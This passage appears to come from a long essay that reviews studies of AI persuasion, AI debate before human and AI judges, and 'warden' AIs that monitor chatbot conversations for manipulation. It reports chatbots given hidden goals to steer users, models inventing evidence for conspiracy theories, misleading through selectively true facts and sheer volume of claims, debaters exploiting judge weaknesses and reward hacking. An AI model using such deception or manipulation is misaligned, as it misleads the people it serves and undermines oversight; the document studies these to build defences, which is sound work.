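The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written at any point. They then used about 50% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. Nobody in any group had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

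AI's advantage seems to come from the speed and volume of its writing. It produced an average of 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When held to roughly the debaters' speed and length, the AI tied with the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far people's views moved, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. Participants also seemed unable to tell when a persuader was making things up, since the share of false claims they heard barely correlated with whether they felt lied to (0.05). These results weaken the view that people respond mainly to good evidence. People may well respond to what looks like good evidence, but few can check 37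 claims in 14 minutes.

An AI advisor could check these claims, so this finding gives some support to the parity argument. If an attacker's advantage is speed, Bob's advisor has it too. The advisor could also shorten a long message before Bob reads it, which might weaken the message as the word limit did. But Bob still has to read the corrections at human speed, and an attacker can make new claims faster than Bob can absorb the replies.

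In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

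A £1 bonus is a small stake, and people may be more careful with their own savings or their vote. All of the persuaders were also strangers who communicated in writing, and Hackenburg and colleagues think human persuaders might do better in person or with an audience that already knows and trusts them. Even so, skilled people with preparation, prize money and coaching lost to general-purpose models in text, which makes it hard to argue that AI can add nothing to what the persuasion industries already do.

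### More persuasion, less accuracy

Two large studies from December 2025 had already shown that chatbots can move political opinions. In one, published in *Nature*, chatbots argued for candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), the chatbots moved Donald Trump's supporters almost four points out of 100 towards Kamala Harris, and moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to ten. About one in 25 Americans and roughly one in ten Canadians and Poles changed how they said they would vote, though people do not always vote as they tell researchers they will.

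The effects were smallest in the American presidential race, where most people had firm views. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, an outside researcher notes that the chatbot made people feel warmer towards the opposing candidate without changing their view of their own candidate. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs* reports that opinions moved by about 10 to 14 points on a less familiar question, whether Massachusetts should legalise psychedelics. This fits Simon's view that settled opinions are hard to change, but it also means AI could have more influence on new issues, where people have not made up their minds.

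It is less clear whether chatbots are more persuasive than ordinary campaigning. Myers and Rosenbluth's *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* reports that in one of the two studies, a short conversation was roughly four times as persuasive as a television advertisement. Chen and colleagues found no such advantage. Their chatbots did about as well as a three-minute video they had picked for being unusually effective, and in a second experiment no better than real campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds. Any advantage over advertising probably depends on the issue, the advertisement and the model.

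The other study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, appeared in *Science* and tested what makes a chatbot persuasive. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Using a larger model or tailoring the arguments to the person mattered less. The most persuasive instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence.

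Where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate. Parmy Olson writes in a Bloomberg column, published in Bulgarian by Investor.bg, that one OpenAI model's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when researchers told it to focus on information.

This is a small, measured example of the process Christiano described in *What failure looks like*. The researchers trained and instructed the models to change minds, which they could measure within minutes. The models became more persuasive, while their accuracy, which nobody was rewarding, declined. The falsehoods may be mostly a by-product of producing so many claims, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. If so, a developer could insist on accuracy without losing much persuasive power, but a developer who cared only about persuasion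 would have little reason to do so.

Chatbots also made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-leaning candidates, according to David Rand, a senior author of both studies. Scientific American reports that this held across countries and models. Rand suspects that the models were copying a pattern in their training data. A perfect fact-checking tool would therefore correct one side more often, which could make it look biased to the people it corrected.

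In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford considers two readings of the finding that facts persuade best. The finding could start an arms race in which each side looks for facts that suit it and invents them when it cannot find any. Stafford is more hopeful, because he doubts that facts would lose all their value even in such a race. Which reading is closer to the truth depends on whether false "facts" persuade as well as true ones.

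### Testing for a truth advantage

If Tarsney is right to expect a truth advantage, an honest advisor could beat a dishonest persuader of equal ability.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested the idea in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory that they found neither clearly true nor clearly false, rated how likely it was to be true, and then talked to an AI that argued either for or against it. An automated fact-checker classed 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false, so when the AI argued against a theory, it was nearly always arguing for the truth.

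| AI persuader | Average shift when arguing for the theory (points) | Average shift when arguing against it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its usual safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

In the first experiment, the AI without safeguards moved people about as far towards the theories as away from them, and the 1.5-point difference could easily be due to chance. Standard GPT-4o gave almost the same result and misled people just as readily. In the last experiment, the researchers allowed newer models to invent evidence, and three of them also shifted beliefs strongly in both directions. So on average, these experiments found no reliable advantage for the truth.

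There were less obvious signs that the truth had an advantage. In the first experiment, arguing against the theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while arguing for it moved only 7% that far. The misleading AI convinced many people that the theory might be partly true, while the honest AI convinced a smaller number to give it up.

People were also more careful about what they would repeat. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. After an AI argued against the theory, the proportion who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22. After a misleading conversation, the proportion who would post in favour rose by at most 9 points, depending on the model. The experiment measured only stated intentions,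 because the researchers did not want anyone to publish falsehoods. But if people believe a false claim and keep it to themselves, it will spread more slowly than the changes in belief suggest.

### Correction and accuracy rules

After each misleading conversation, the researchers told participants that the AI had deceived them, and an AI corrected the false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before the first conversation.

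This is encouraging for defensive tools, but the conditions were nearly ideal. The correction came minutes after the deception, from a source with a complete record of what the first AI wrote, and it began with an admission that the first AI had misled the person. If a chatbot misleads Bob in private, his advisor may never see the conversation, and he might hear the other side weeks later from someone he doesn't trust.

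Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments also worked fairly well, reducing its power to promote the theories by about two-thirds. In 15% of these conversations, it did not argue for the theory, and often argued against it while setting out the facts. Those conversations lowered belief by 14 points. In the rest, it had about 64% of the standard model's effect.

The same rule had little effect on the AI that argued against the theories. Its average shift was 11.0 points with the rule and 12.9 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy rules may therefore give the truth much of the advantage it lacked with the ordinary models. Following such a rule removes most of a dishonest persuader's influence but little of an honest advisor's.

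However, a persuader who wants to mislead people will choose a model without the rule. One model in the fourth experiment, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to mislead. Even when the researchers told it to promote a theory, belief in that theory fell by 14 points on average, and only 3.6% of the model's claims were false, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 4.6, 82% for Grok 4 and 89% for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer can therefore build a capable model that resists such instructions, but that does not protect people from other developers' models.

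Rules that require accuracy also miss a lot of misleading persuasion. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that the quarter of misleading conversations in which standard GPT-4o's claims were most accurate still raised belief in the theory by 11.5 points, almost the same as its overall average of 11.9. The AI picked out suggestive facts, left out their context, and placed true statements side by side so that they implied something false. The one-sided message to Bob worked the same way, and a tool that checked each sentence separately would find few problems.

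### Why debunking conversations work

Researchers once commonly assumed that a short conversation would do little to change a firm belief in a conspiracy theory. On one view, which Mercier shares, these beliefs serve social purposes, such as showing loyalty to a group, more than they reflect an effort to find the truth. If so, evidence should make little difference.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested this on people who did believe a theory, with an average belief rating of about 81 out of 100. In their first experiment, with 1,290 people, an AI argued against each person's theory. The researchers then changed one feature of the conversation at a time to see which mattered.

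| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Original version | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| AI's replies cut to about half the length | 13.8 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to use no facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

Removing the facts and arguments was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Without them, the AI was just as friendly and relied on stories, analogies and appeals to empathy, but it persuaded far fewer people. When participants explained what had convinced them, they mostly mentioned facts and logic that addressed their own reasons for believing, and few mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness.

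A second experiment, with 903 people, tested whether lowering belief required a conversation. A full conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, a single message written for that person lowered it by 11.8, and a chat about something unrelated lowered it by 1.4. After adjusting for earlier beliefs, Costello and colleagues estimate that the single message had 79% of the conversation's effect. This is useful for tools that add a short note to something a person is reading, because a note takes much less attention than a conversation.

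The effect was also large, at about 7 points, among people whose friends and family mostly shared the belief. People who trusted AI less still changed their minds, but by less. These results count against the idea that such beliefs are purely about loyalty. They also partly support the view that people are not gullible, since good evidence changed their minds much more than friendly talk without evidence did. But the experiments on promoting conspiracy theories show that invented evidence can work about as well as good evidence.

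The result for shorter replies may be compatible with the finding that AI wins by volume. In *Just the Facts*, halving the length of the replies did not detectably weaken their effect, whereas in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, holding AI to human speed and length made it 4.2 points less persuasive. But the shorter replies still contained about two-thirds of the original claims, while the restricted AI was left with only about one-third. *Just the Facts* could also reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, so it might well have missed a loss of 4. Volume may also matter more in a policy dispute, where each side has many considerations, than when one well-chosen fact can undermine a theory.

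New conspiracy theories tend to spread just after a shocking event, when facts are scarce. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran one experiment within 11 days of the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in 2024 and another about a week after the activist Charlie Kirk was assassinated in 2025. In both, conversations with an AI lowered people's belief in their own theory by about 7 points compared with a chat about something else. The conversations also lowered it by about 6 points more than a list of the known facts did.

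Almost nothing was known about the motives of Trump's attacker, so the AI relied less on evidence than it does with older theories. It more often pointed out how much was still unknown and asked what would count as support for the theory. An advisor can therefore be useful even when there is little evidence, by helping people withhold judgment until there is more.

It is less clear whether this carries over to later events. Two months later, after a gunman was found hiding on Trump's property, people who had talked to the AI about the first attack were less likely to think the truth about the second would stay hidden. But the conversations about Kirk had no detectable effect on beliefs about a later attack on a church in Michigan. Those participants did score 3.3 points lower on a general measure of belief in conspiracies, though the difference was barely statistically significant.

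### How long the effects last

Opinions revert, as the sceptics expect, but not completely. Rand told the news agency AFP that after a month, about half of the persuasive effect remained in Britain and a third in the United States. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, 57% of the chatbot's effect on views about immigration remained after five weeks, as did almost exactly the same share of the video's effect.

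Hackenburg and colleagues followed people for longer. In September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months.

The remaining 1.9 points is small, but it is more than would be left if the effect had faded at a steady rate. If the effect had halved every month, for example, less than 0.02 points would have been left after ten months. Most of the change seems to wear off fairly quickly and a small part to last, although the margin of error for the 1.9 points runs from 0.4 to 3.3.

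The effects of debunking may last longer than those of deception. Costello, Pennycook and Rand report that the fall in conspiracy beliefs in their original 2024 study had not changed substantially two months later. If corrections lasted and deceptions faded, the truth would have a real advantage. Nobody knows whether deceptions fade, because researchers who mislead participants have a duty to correct them straight away, and so cannot measure how long the false belief would have lasted.

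### Long exposure outside experiments

Participants in these experiments mostly had a single conversation on each issue, for pay, with an AI they had no history with. Someone who uses the same assistant every day for years is in a very different position, and none of these studies followed such people.

The sceptics' point about attention is strongest for chatbots that people don't already use. A campaign that wants to talk to Bob has to get him to click, and the advertising test by Chen and colleagues suggests that he probably won't. But hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that some of those conversations are about politics. The company that runs Bob's assistant already has his attention. It could decide which positions the assistant will argue for, and it wouldn't need him to accept an invitation to talk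 about politics.

The effects of repeated conversations could also add up. Suppose each one still moves Bob by 1.9 points after ten months. If these effects added up in full, ten conversations would move him by 19 points. If the later conversations only repeated arguments he had already heard, they might hardly move him beyond the first 1.9. Whether the effects accumulate matters more for the gradual erosion of judgment than the size of any single effect, and Hackenburg and colleagues name it as a question for future research.

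Familiarity with AI might make people easier or harder to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI wrote all the replies but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in convincing a machine. The topics were trivial, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. On immigration, Chen and colleagues found that it made no detectable difference whether the chatbot called itself a human or an AI.

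The experiments on conspiracy theories also gave mixed results. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade of both truths and falsehoods, while people who used it often were harder to persuade. Long use might therefore make Bob more trusting and easier to persuade, or it might teach him to recognize weak answers. The experiments compared different people at one point in time, so they can't show which would happen to the same person over time.

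Outside experiments, Bob also hears from neighbours, newspapers and rival campaigns, who would dispute a slanted assistant's claims. The success of immediate corrections suggests that a good opposing case can undo much of the assistant's influence. This protection weakens if he relies on the same assistant to summarise what these other sources say.

The evidence supports sceptics who doubt that unfamiliar chatbots could suddenly persuade large numbers of people, since such chatbots would struggle to find an audience and their effects would mostly fade. It is much less reassuring about a slight, steady slant in an assistant that people already rely on. An effect of one or two points would be hard to detect in any single experiment, but even a smaller effect can decide a close election.

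## Debates between AIs before human judges

Debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Experiments with real judges usually test this with a simpler form of debate than the theory describes. The AIs exchange a few short arguments, and the judge reads all of them and chooses an answer. The dispute isn't narrowed to one small claim, as it was in the flood debate.

### Early failures and hidden texts

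The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people write one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, then showed both to people who had not read the full text. The arguments did not help these readers. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by the same group, added a round of counter-arguments, but people still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

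Debate did better when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single debater argues for one assigned answer, right or wrong. With human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time after debate and 74% after consultancy. With AI debaters, the figures were 78% and 80%, with no detectable difference between them. Judges thought the AIs were poor at answering their opponents' points.

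By the following year, AI debaters had improved. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had AIs argue about science-fiction stories that the judges had not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% with no help. The researchers also made the AIs more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to win. This made AI judges more accurate after debate but less accurate after consultancy, which is good evidence that persuasive skill can help judges find the truth when AIs argue against each other.

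However, a tool marked which quotations came from the story, and the judges knew to trust only those. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without such a tool, a dishonest debater could make up a different story. They also trained their judges and kept only 21 of the original 30.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic, with weaker AIs as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

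These judges mostly lacked information. Voters often have a different problem, which is that they already believe something false.

### Judges who start from a false belief

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological developments, such as quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic.

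For example, some people believed that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They had to say whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s (the correct answer) or only funded research and gave up. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, argued for the two answers in three turns of up to 100 words each. The honest copy cited Concorde. The other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Each person judged one debate and answered the question before and after it.

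| Procedure and starting belief | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, true belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, false belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| **Debate, everyone** | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, true belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy, false belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| **Consultancy, everyone** | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

After debate, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched the other way. After consultancy, in which people heard from a single persuasive AI, the switches roughly cancelled out, so accuracy did not improve. Yet consultancy raised average confidence more, from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after debate.

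The gain from debate is unlikely to be due to chance, but most of it came from people who started with a false belief, and they still did worse than random guessing. The two groups also started at different levels, and their final scores differ by only nine points, which could easily be due to chance with so few people.

In another experiment, people answered a related question after the debate instead of the one the AIs had argued about. They were right 58.4% of the time, nearly the same as for the debated question, but the researchers could not distinguish this result from guessing.

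### Prior views about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject people have strong feelings about. The study recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims such as that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. The judges could question the debaters, which were copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources.

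Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, with sceptics and people with mainstream views each gaining about seven points. After consultancy, the sceptics' accuracy rose from 59.3% to 64.3%, while the mainstream group's fell from 63.4% to about 56%. Debate's advantage over consultancy was therefore much larger for the mainstream group, mainly because consultancy had misled them. People who started with the right answer gave it up about half the time when a consultant argued for a false one.

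This is encouraging for public controversies, since debate helped people on both sides by about the same amount. But the sceptics were nearly as accurate as everyone else to begin with, so their general outlook had not misled them much on these claims. Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

### Several judges instead of one

Carro and colleagues sorted 216 people who had already judged debates into 72 groups of three and combined their answers to see whether groups would do better. The members of a group never met. A simple majority vote was right in 43.1% of groups before the debates and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The 65.3% was the best result for human judges, although it was a net gain of only two groups over the simple majority vote.

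Majority voting improves accuracy when judges are usually right and reduces it when they are usually wrong. Three independent judges who are each right 57.6% of the time would reach a correct majority about 61% of the time. If each were right only 44.4% of the time, like the people who started from a false belief, the majority would be right about 42% of the time. In the experiment, groups in which most members had started from a false belief came very close to this, reaching the right answer by simple majority 41.7% of the time. A vote after a debate would therefore be least reliable on subjects that most of the public misunderstands.

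Judges' confidence was a useful sign of whether they were right. Post-debate judgments with a confidence of at least 85 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only about a quarter of all post-debate judgments.

In another experiment, small groups discussed the debate in a chat room for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy barely changed (63.0% before, 62.2% after), but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

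### AI judges and uniform panels

Developers who want to train AI through debate would need far more verdicts than people can supply, so they would probably use AI judges for most of them. Carro and colleagues tested eight models in this role. These are the results for six of them when the researchers gave them no starting belief:

| AI judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
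| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a small model, were clearly too large to be due to chance. The stronger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so a debate could help them little, while the small ones may have been unable to evaluate the arguments.

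The researchers also instructed AI judges to start from a true or a false belief. Debate then partly corrected some models, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief from 3.5% to 20.2%, but Claude Sonnet 4 moved slightly further towards whatever it had been told to believe. Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges human-like personas and beliefs, and these judges reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, better than the study's human judges. Results from AI judges seem to depend heavily on the model and its instructions, which makes them a poor guide to how people would judge.

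A test with a panel of AI judges raised a more basic doubt about debate. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate and then discussed it. When outnumbered, a copy with the true belief gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while a copy with the false belief gave up the wrong answer 17.7% of the time. Wrong positions may therefore be more persuasive than right ones in panels made up of copies of one model, but debate needs right positions to be more persuasive. Alternatively, the copies given the false belief may have followed their instructions more closely.

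In panels of different models, the pattern reversed. Outnumbered judges with a false belief changed their minds more often than those with a true one, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the benefit may not come from using different models. The result is still a reason not to rely on many copies of one AI to check each other.

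### Do debaters argue better for what they believe?

On moral questions, researchers can't score a judge's answer as right or wrong, but they can test whether an AI argues less well for a position it rejects. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models about moral dilemmas and contested questions several times in different wordings. They kept the 145 questions on which every model gave consistent answers, and treated those answers as each model's beliefs. The models then debated before an AI judge.

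All four won more often when they argued for what they believed. This gives some support to the idea that lying is harder, but the judge's own views may explain the result instead. The judge was a similar kind of model and probably shared many of the debaters' moral views, so a debater arguing for its own belief may often have been arguing for the judge's too. The judge picked the same side in about 85% of repeated debates on a question, whoever was debating. When another model compared individual arguments without being told what the debaters believed, it rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

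Even if the advantage is real, it favours sincere debaters, who can still be wrong. A well-meaning AI that was wrong about wild animals would have the same advantage when it argued for clearing the forests. Also, when the researchers described a judge who disagreed with the models, the models tended to choose the side they expected the judge to favour. A debater that does this with Bob would give him better arguments for what he already thinks.

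### Working together to find the disagreement

A debater has to keep defending its answer even after its opponent has shown it to be wrong. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tried letting the AIs change their minds:

1. Two AIs answer a question independently, and the researchers keep only questions on which they disagree.
2. Each AI reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, the specific premise or step that divides them.
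3. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's.
4. They repeat this for up to five turns or until they agree, and a judge gives the final answer.

On 620 expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method, 57.0% when the two AIs gave separate advice, 49.2% with debate, and 19.6% with no help.

The judges were small AI models. The two advisors agreed in at least 96% of cases, and in the cases the researchers report, the judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. The score therefore mostly measures how often the advisors agreed on the correct answer. Always following the better advisor in each pair would have scored slightly higher, at 64.6%, but a judge would have to know which advisor was better.

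The method also assumes that both AIs are broadly honest, and Jiang and colleagues warn that the AIs may agree on a wrong answer. This is a serious weakness in a tool meant to protect human judgment, because a person who sees two experts agree has little reason to think further. Bob might find the crux more useful than the agreement. If two AIs told him that their dispute about Alice's plan came down to how many flats developers would build, he would know what to look into.

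### What 57.6% means for someone relying on debate

Out of 100 people like those in the debate group, about 41 would be right before the debate and 58 after it. Because the group was small, the margin of error on the second figure runs from roughly 47% to 67%. Debate fairly clearly helped these people, but it is much less clear that it made them more accurate than a coin toss.

The figure does not predict how the general public would do, because the researchers deliberately included many people with false beliefs, gave them at most 600 words to read, and told them not to look anything up. The 88% that Khan and colleagues recorded suggests how much better people might do with training and quotations they can trust.

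The AI models in the table above, apart from Gemma, answered the same questions correctly 85% to 93% of the time without any debate. If Bob had good reason to think an AI was honest, he would do much better to ask it directly. Following a single AI beats judging a debate of this kind whenever that AI gives the right answer more than about 58% of the time. Debate looks better when compared with consultancy, because the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time.

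Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used a more realistic comparison in *Confirmation bias*. They gave 192 people questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, and let them consult an AI whose own answers were right 75% of the time. Half the participants first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers. They got 73% of the questions right, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither group did better than the AI. Reading both sides did help people when the AI was wrong. Debate may therefore work best as a safeguard when people have a specific reason to doubt their AI.

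Training can still work if some verdicts are wrong. But when judges started with a false belief, the honest side lost more often than it won, so training on their verdicts would reward the wrong answers. Carro and colleagues describe two recent attempts to train models with debate. One reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. The other made answers to mathematical questions more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

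### How to test debate on political and moral questions

Carro and colleagues left out political questions because many have no agreed answer to score a judge against. But some political disputes depend on facts. Researchers could recruit supporters and opponents of rent control and ask them what happened to rents in cities where an evaluation is finished but not yet public. They could randomly assign people to a debate, a single AI that chooses its own answer, a set of sources, or no help. Everyone would answer again a month later. Each group would need roughly 1,600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference.

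Moral questions need a different standard, and Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions offer one. Suppose the question is whether a city should put lower rents ahead of green space. One group would study it for several weeks with full access to information and no AI debate. Another would judge a short debate and then do the same study. If debate helps people reach considered judgments, it should move them towards the views they hold after the study, and the two groups should end up with similar views. If the groups' views differed widely, the debate would have influenced the second group in a way that weeks of study did not undo.

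The researchers should also give the stronger AI to one side in half the debates and to the other side in the rest. If the verdicts followed the stronger AI, the judges would be responding to the debaters' skill rather than the merits of the case. The researchers could tell this without knowing which side was right.

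## Tests of AI warnings and AI fact-checking

Few people will sit through a debate between AIs before every decision. A warning takes much less time, because it can appear while they are already talking to a chatbot or reading a post. In 2026, several research groups tested such warnings on people. AI fact-checking was already in public use by then. In June 2026, AI wrote more than half of the fact-checking notes that the social network X showed its users.

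### A warden that watches the conversation

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested something close to Christiano's protective advisor. Their "warden" is a second AI that reads a person's conversation with a chatbot. After each chatbot message, it either stays silent or sends the person a short private note about what looks wrong and what to do. It cannot block or rewrite messages or see the chatbot's private reasoning.

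Each of the 120 participants made four decisions while talking to a chatbot:

- which of two candidates to hire;
- how much access to their files to give an AI that was building them a website;
- whether to present a bold or a safe business plan to a board;
- which of three simulated funds to invest in.

In two of the four conversations, the chatbot had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to hire the weaker candidate or pick a fund that paid the broker a high fee. In the other two, it helped honestly. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a warden for all four conversations or for none.

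The chatbot achieved its hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The first figure includes anyone who would have made the same choice without persuasion, but the 35-point difference between the groups is good evidence that the warden protected people. The warden reduced the chatbot's success by 45 points in the investment task, 39 in the file task and 38 in the board task. In the hiring task the reduction was only 19 points, which could be due to chance.

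The warden also raised false alarms about honest chatbots. When the chatbot was honest, people with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often than people without a warden. In the hiring task, the warden often mistook an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. In one note, it accused the chatbot of trying to overturn the user's decision because the chatbot had raised doubts about the user's preferred candidate, as a good advisor should. In the investment task, the honest chatbot favoured the fund with the highest expected return. Some users already wanted to avoid the worst possible outcome, and the warden encouraged them by treating the chatbot's advice as suspicious.

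Other false alarms did less damage. Users who refused an honest request for access to a folder usually offered something narrower, such as pasting in the relevant text. In the board task, people with a warden chose the better plan more often even when the chatbot was honest.

### How common manipulation has to be

Whether a warden does more good than harm depends on how many conversations are manipulative. Let *m* be that share, and count a successful manipulation and a lost good decision as equally bad. The warden prevents 35.0 bad decisions per 100 manipulative conversations and spoils 8.6 good ones per 100 honest conversations. It breaks even when

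35.0 × *m* = 8.6 × (1 − *m*),

which gives *m* = 8.6 / 43.6, or about 19.7%.

Suppose Bob's town has 1,000 such conversations and 50 of them are manipulative. Wardens would prevent about 18 bad decisions and spoil about 82 good ones. Wardens would prevent 105 bad decisions and spoil 60 good ones if 300 of the conversations were manipulative.

The two errors are rarely equally bad, though. If falling for a manipulation is ten times as bad as missing good advice, as it might be when a warden guards someone's life savings, the break-even share drops to about 2.4%. The 8.6-point loss is also uncertain, because it comes from only about 240 honest conversations. The true loss could be close to zero or about twice as large, and doubling it would raise the break-even share to 33% if the two errors were weighted equally.

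Estimates of how common manipulation is depend on what counts as manipulation. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark that found manipulative patterns in roughly half of conversations across 14 AI models. That benchmark counts flattery and favouritism towards a brand, whereas the warden's 35-point benefit came from protecting people against chatbots with a deliberate hidden goal. The warden may not help as much against a chatbot that merely flatters.

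Bob could improve the odds by turning the warden on for salespeople and strangers and leaving it off for his own assistant. This would avoid many false alarms, but it would leave him unprotected if the assistant had a slight, steady bias.

### Weaker and stronger wardens

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which an AI played the user. These covered 14 situations, including a vote, a hospital's treatment decisions and a sandboxed AI asking for internet access. In the main comparison, wardens cut the manipulator's success from 34.7% to 12.3%, but they also reduced good outcomes with honest chatbots by 14.8 percentage points. By the same calculation, about 40% of conversations would have to be manipulative for the wardens' benefit to equal their harm.

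The simulations tested whether a warden has to be as capable as the manipulator:

| Warden | Manipulator's success |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| Weak (the same model as the simulated user) | 13.5% |
| Middle | 12.8% |
| Strong (the same model as the manipulator) | 10.8% |

Having any warden provided nearly all the protection. Replacing a weak warden with a strong one reduced the manipulator's success by only another 2.7 points.

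The content of the warning also seemed to matter. The manipulator's success rate was 23 points lower when the warden could explain its concerns than when it could send only a fixed notice of risk. The researchers also tested a simpler defence, telling the simulated user to watch for pressure and ask for evidence, and only some of the wardens did better.

Simulated users are a poor guide to how much a warden would help people. They followed its advice much more closely than the human participants did, and each model made nearly the same decision every time. The simulations are more useful for comparing wardens.

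### Support for the parity argument

These results go further than the parity argument in one respect, because the warden often succeeded despite being less capable than the manipulator. In the human study, the warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash and the manipulator the stronger Gemini 3 Flash. This is encouraging for anyone who fears that defenders' models will always be a generation behind.

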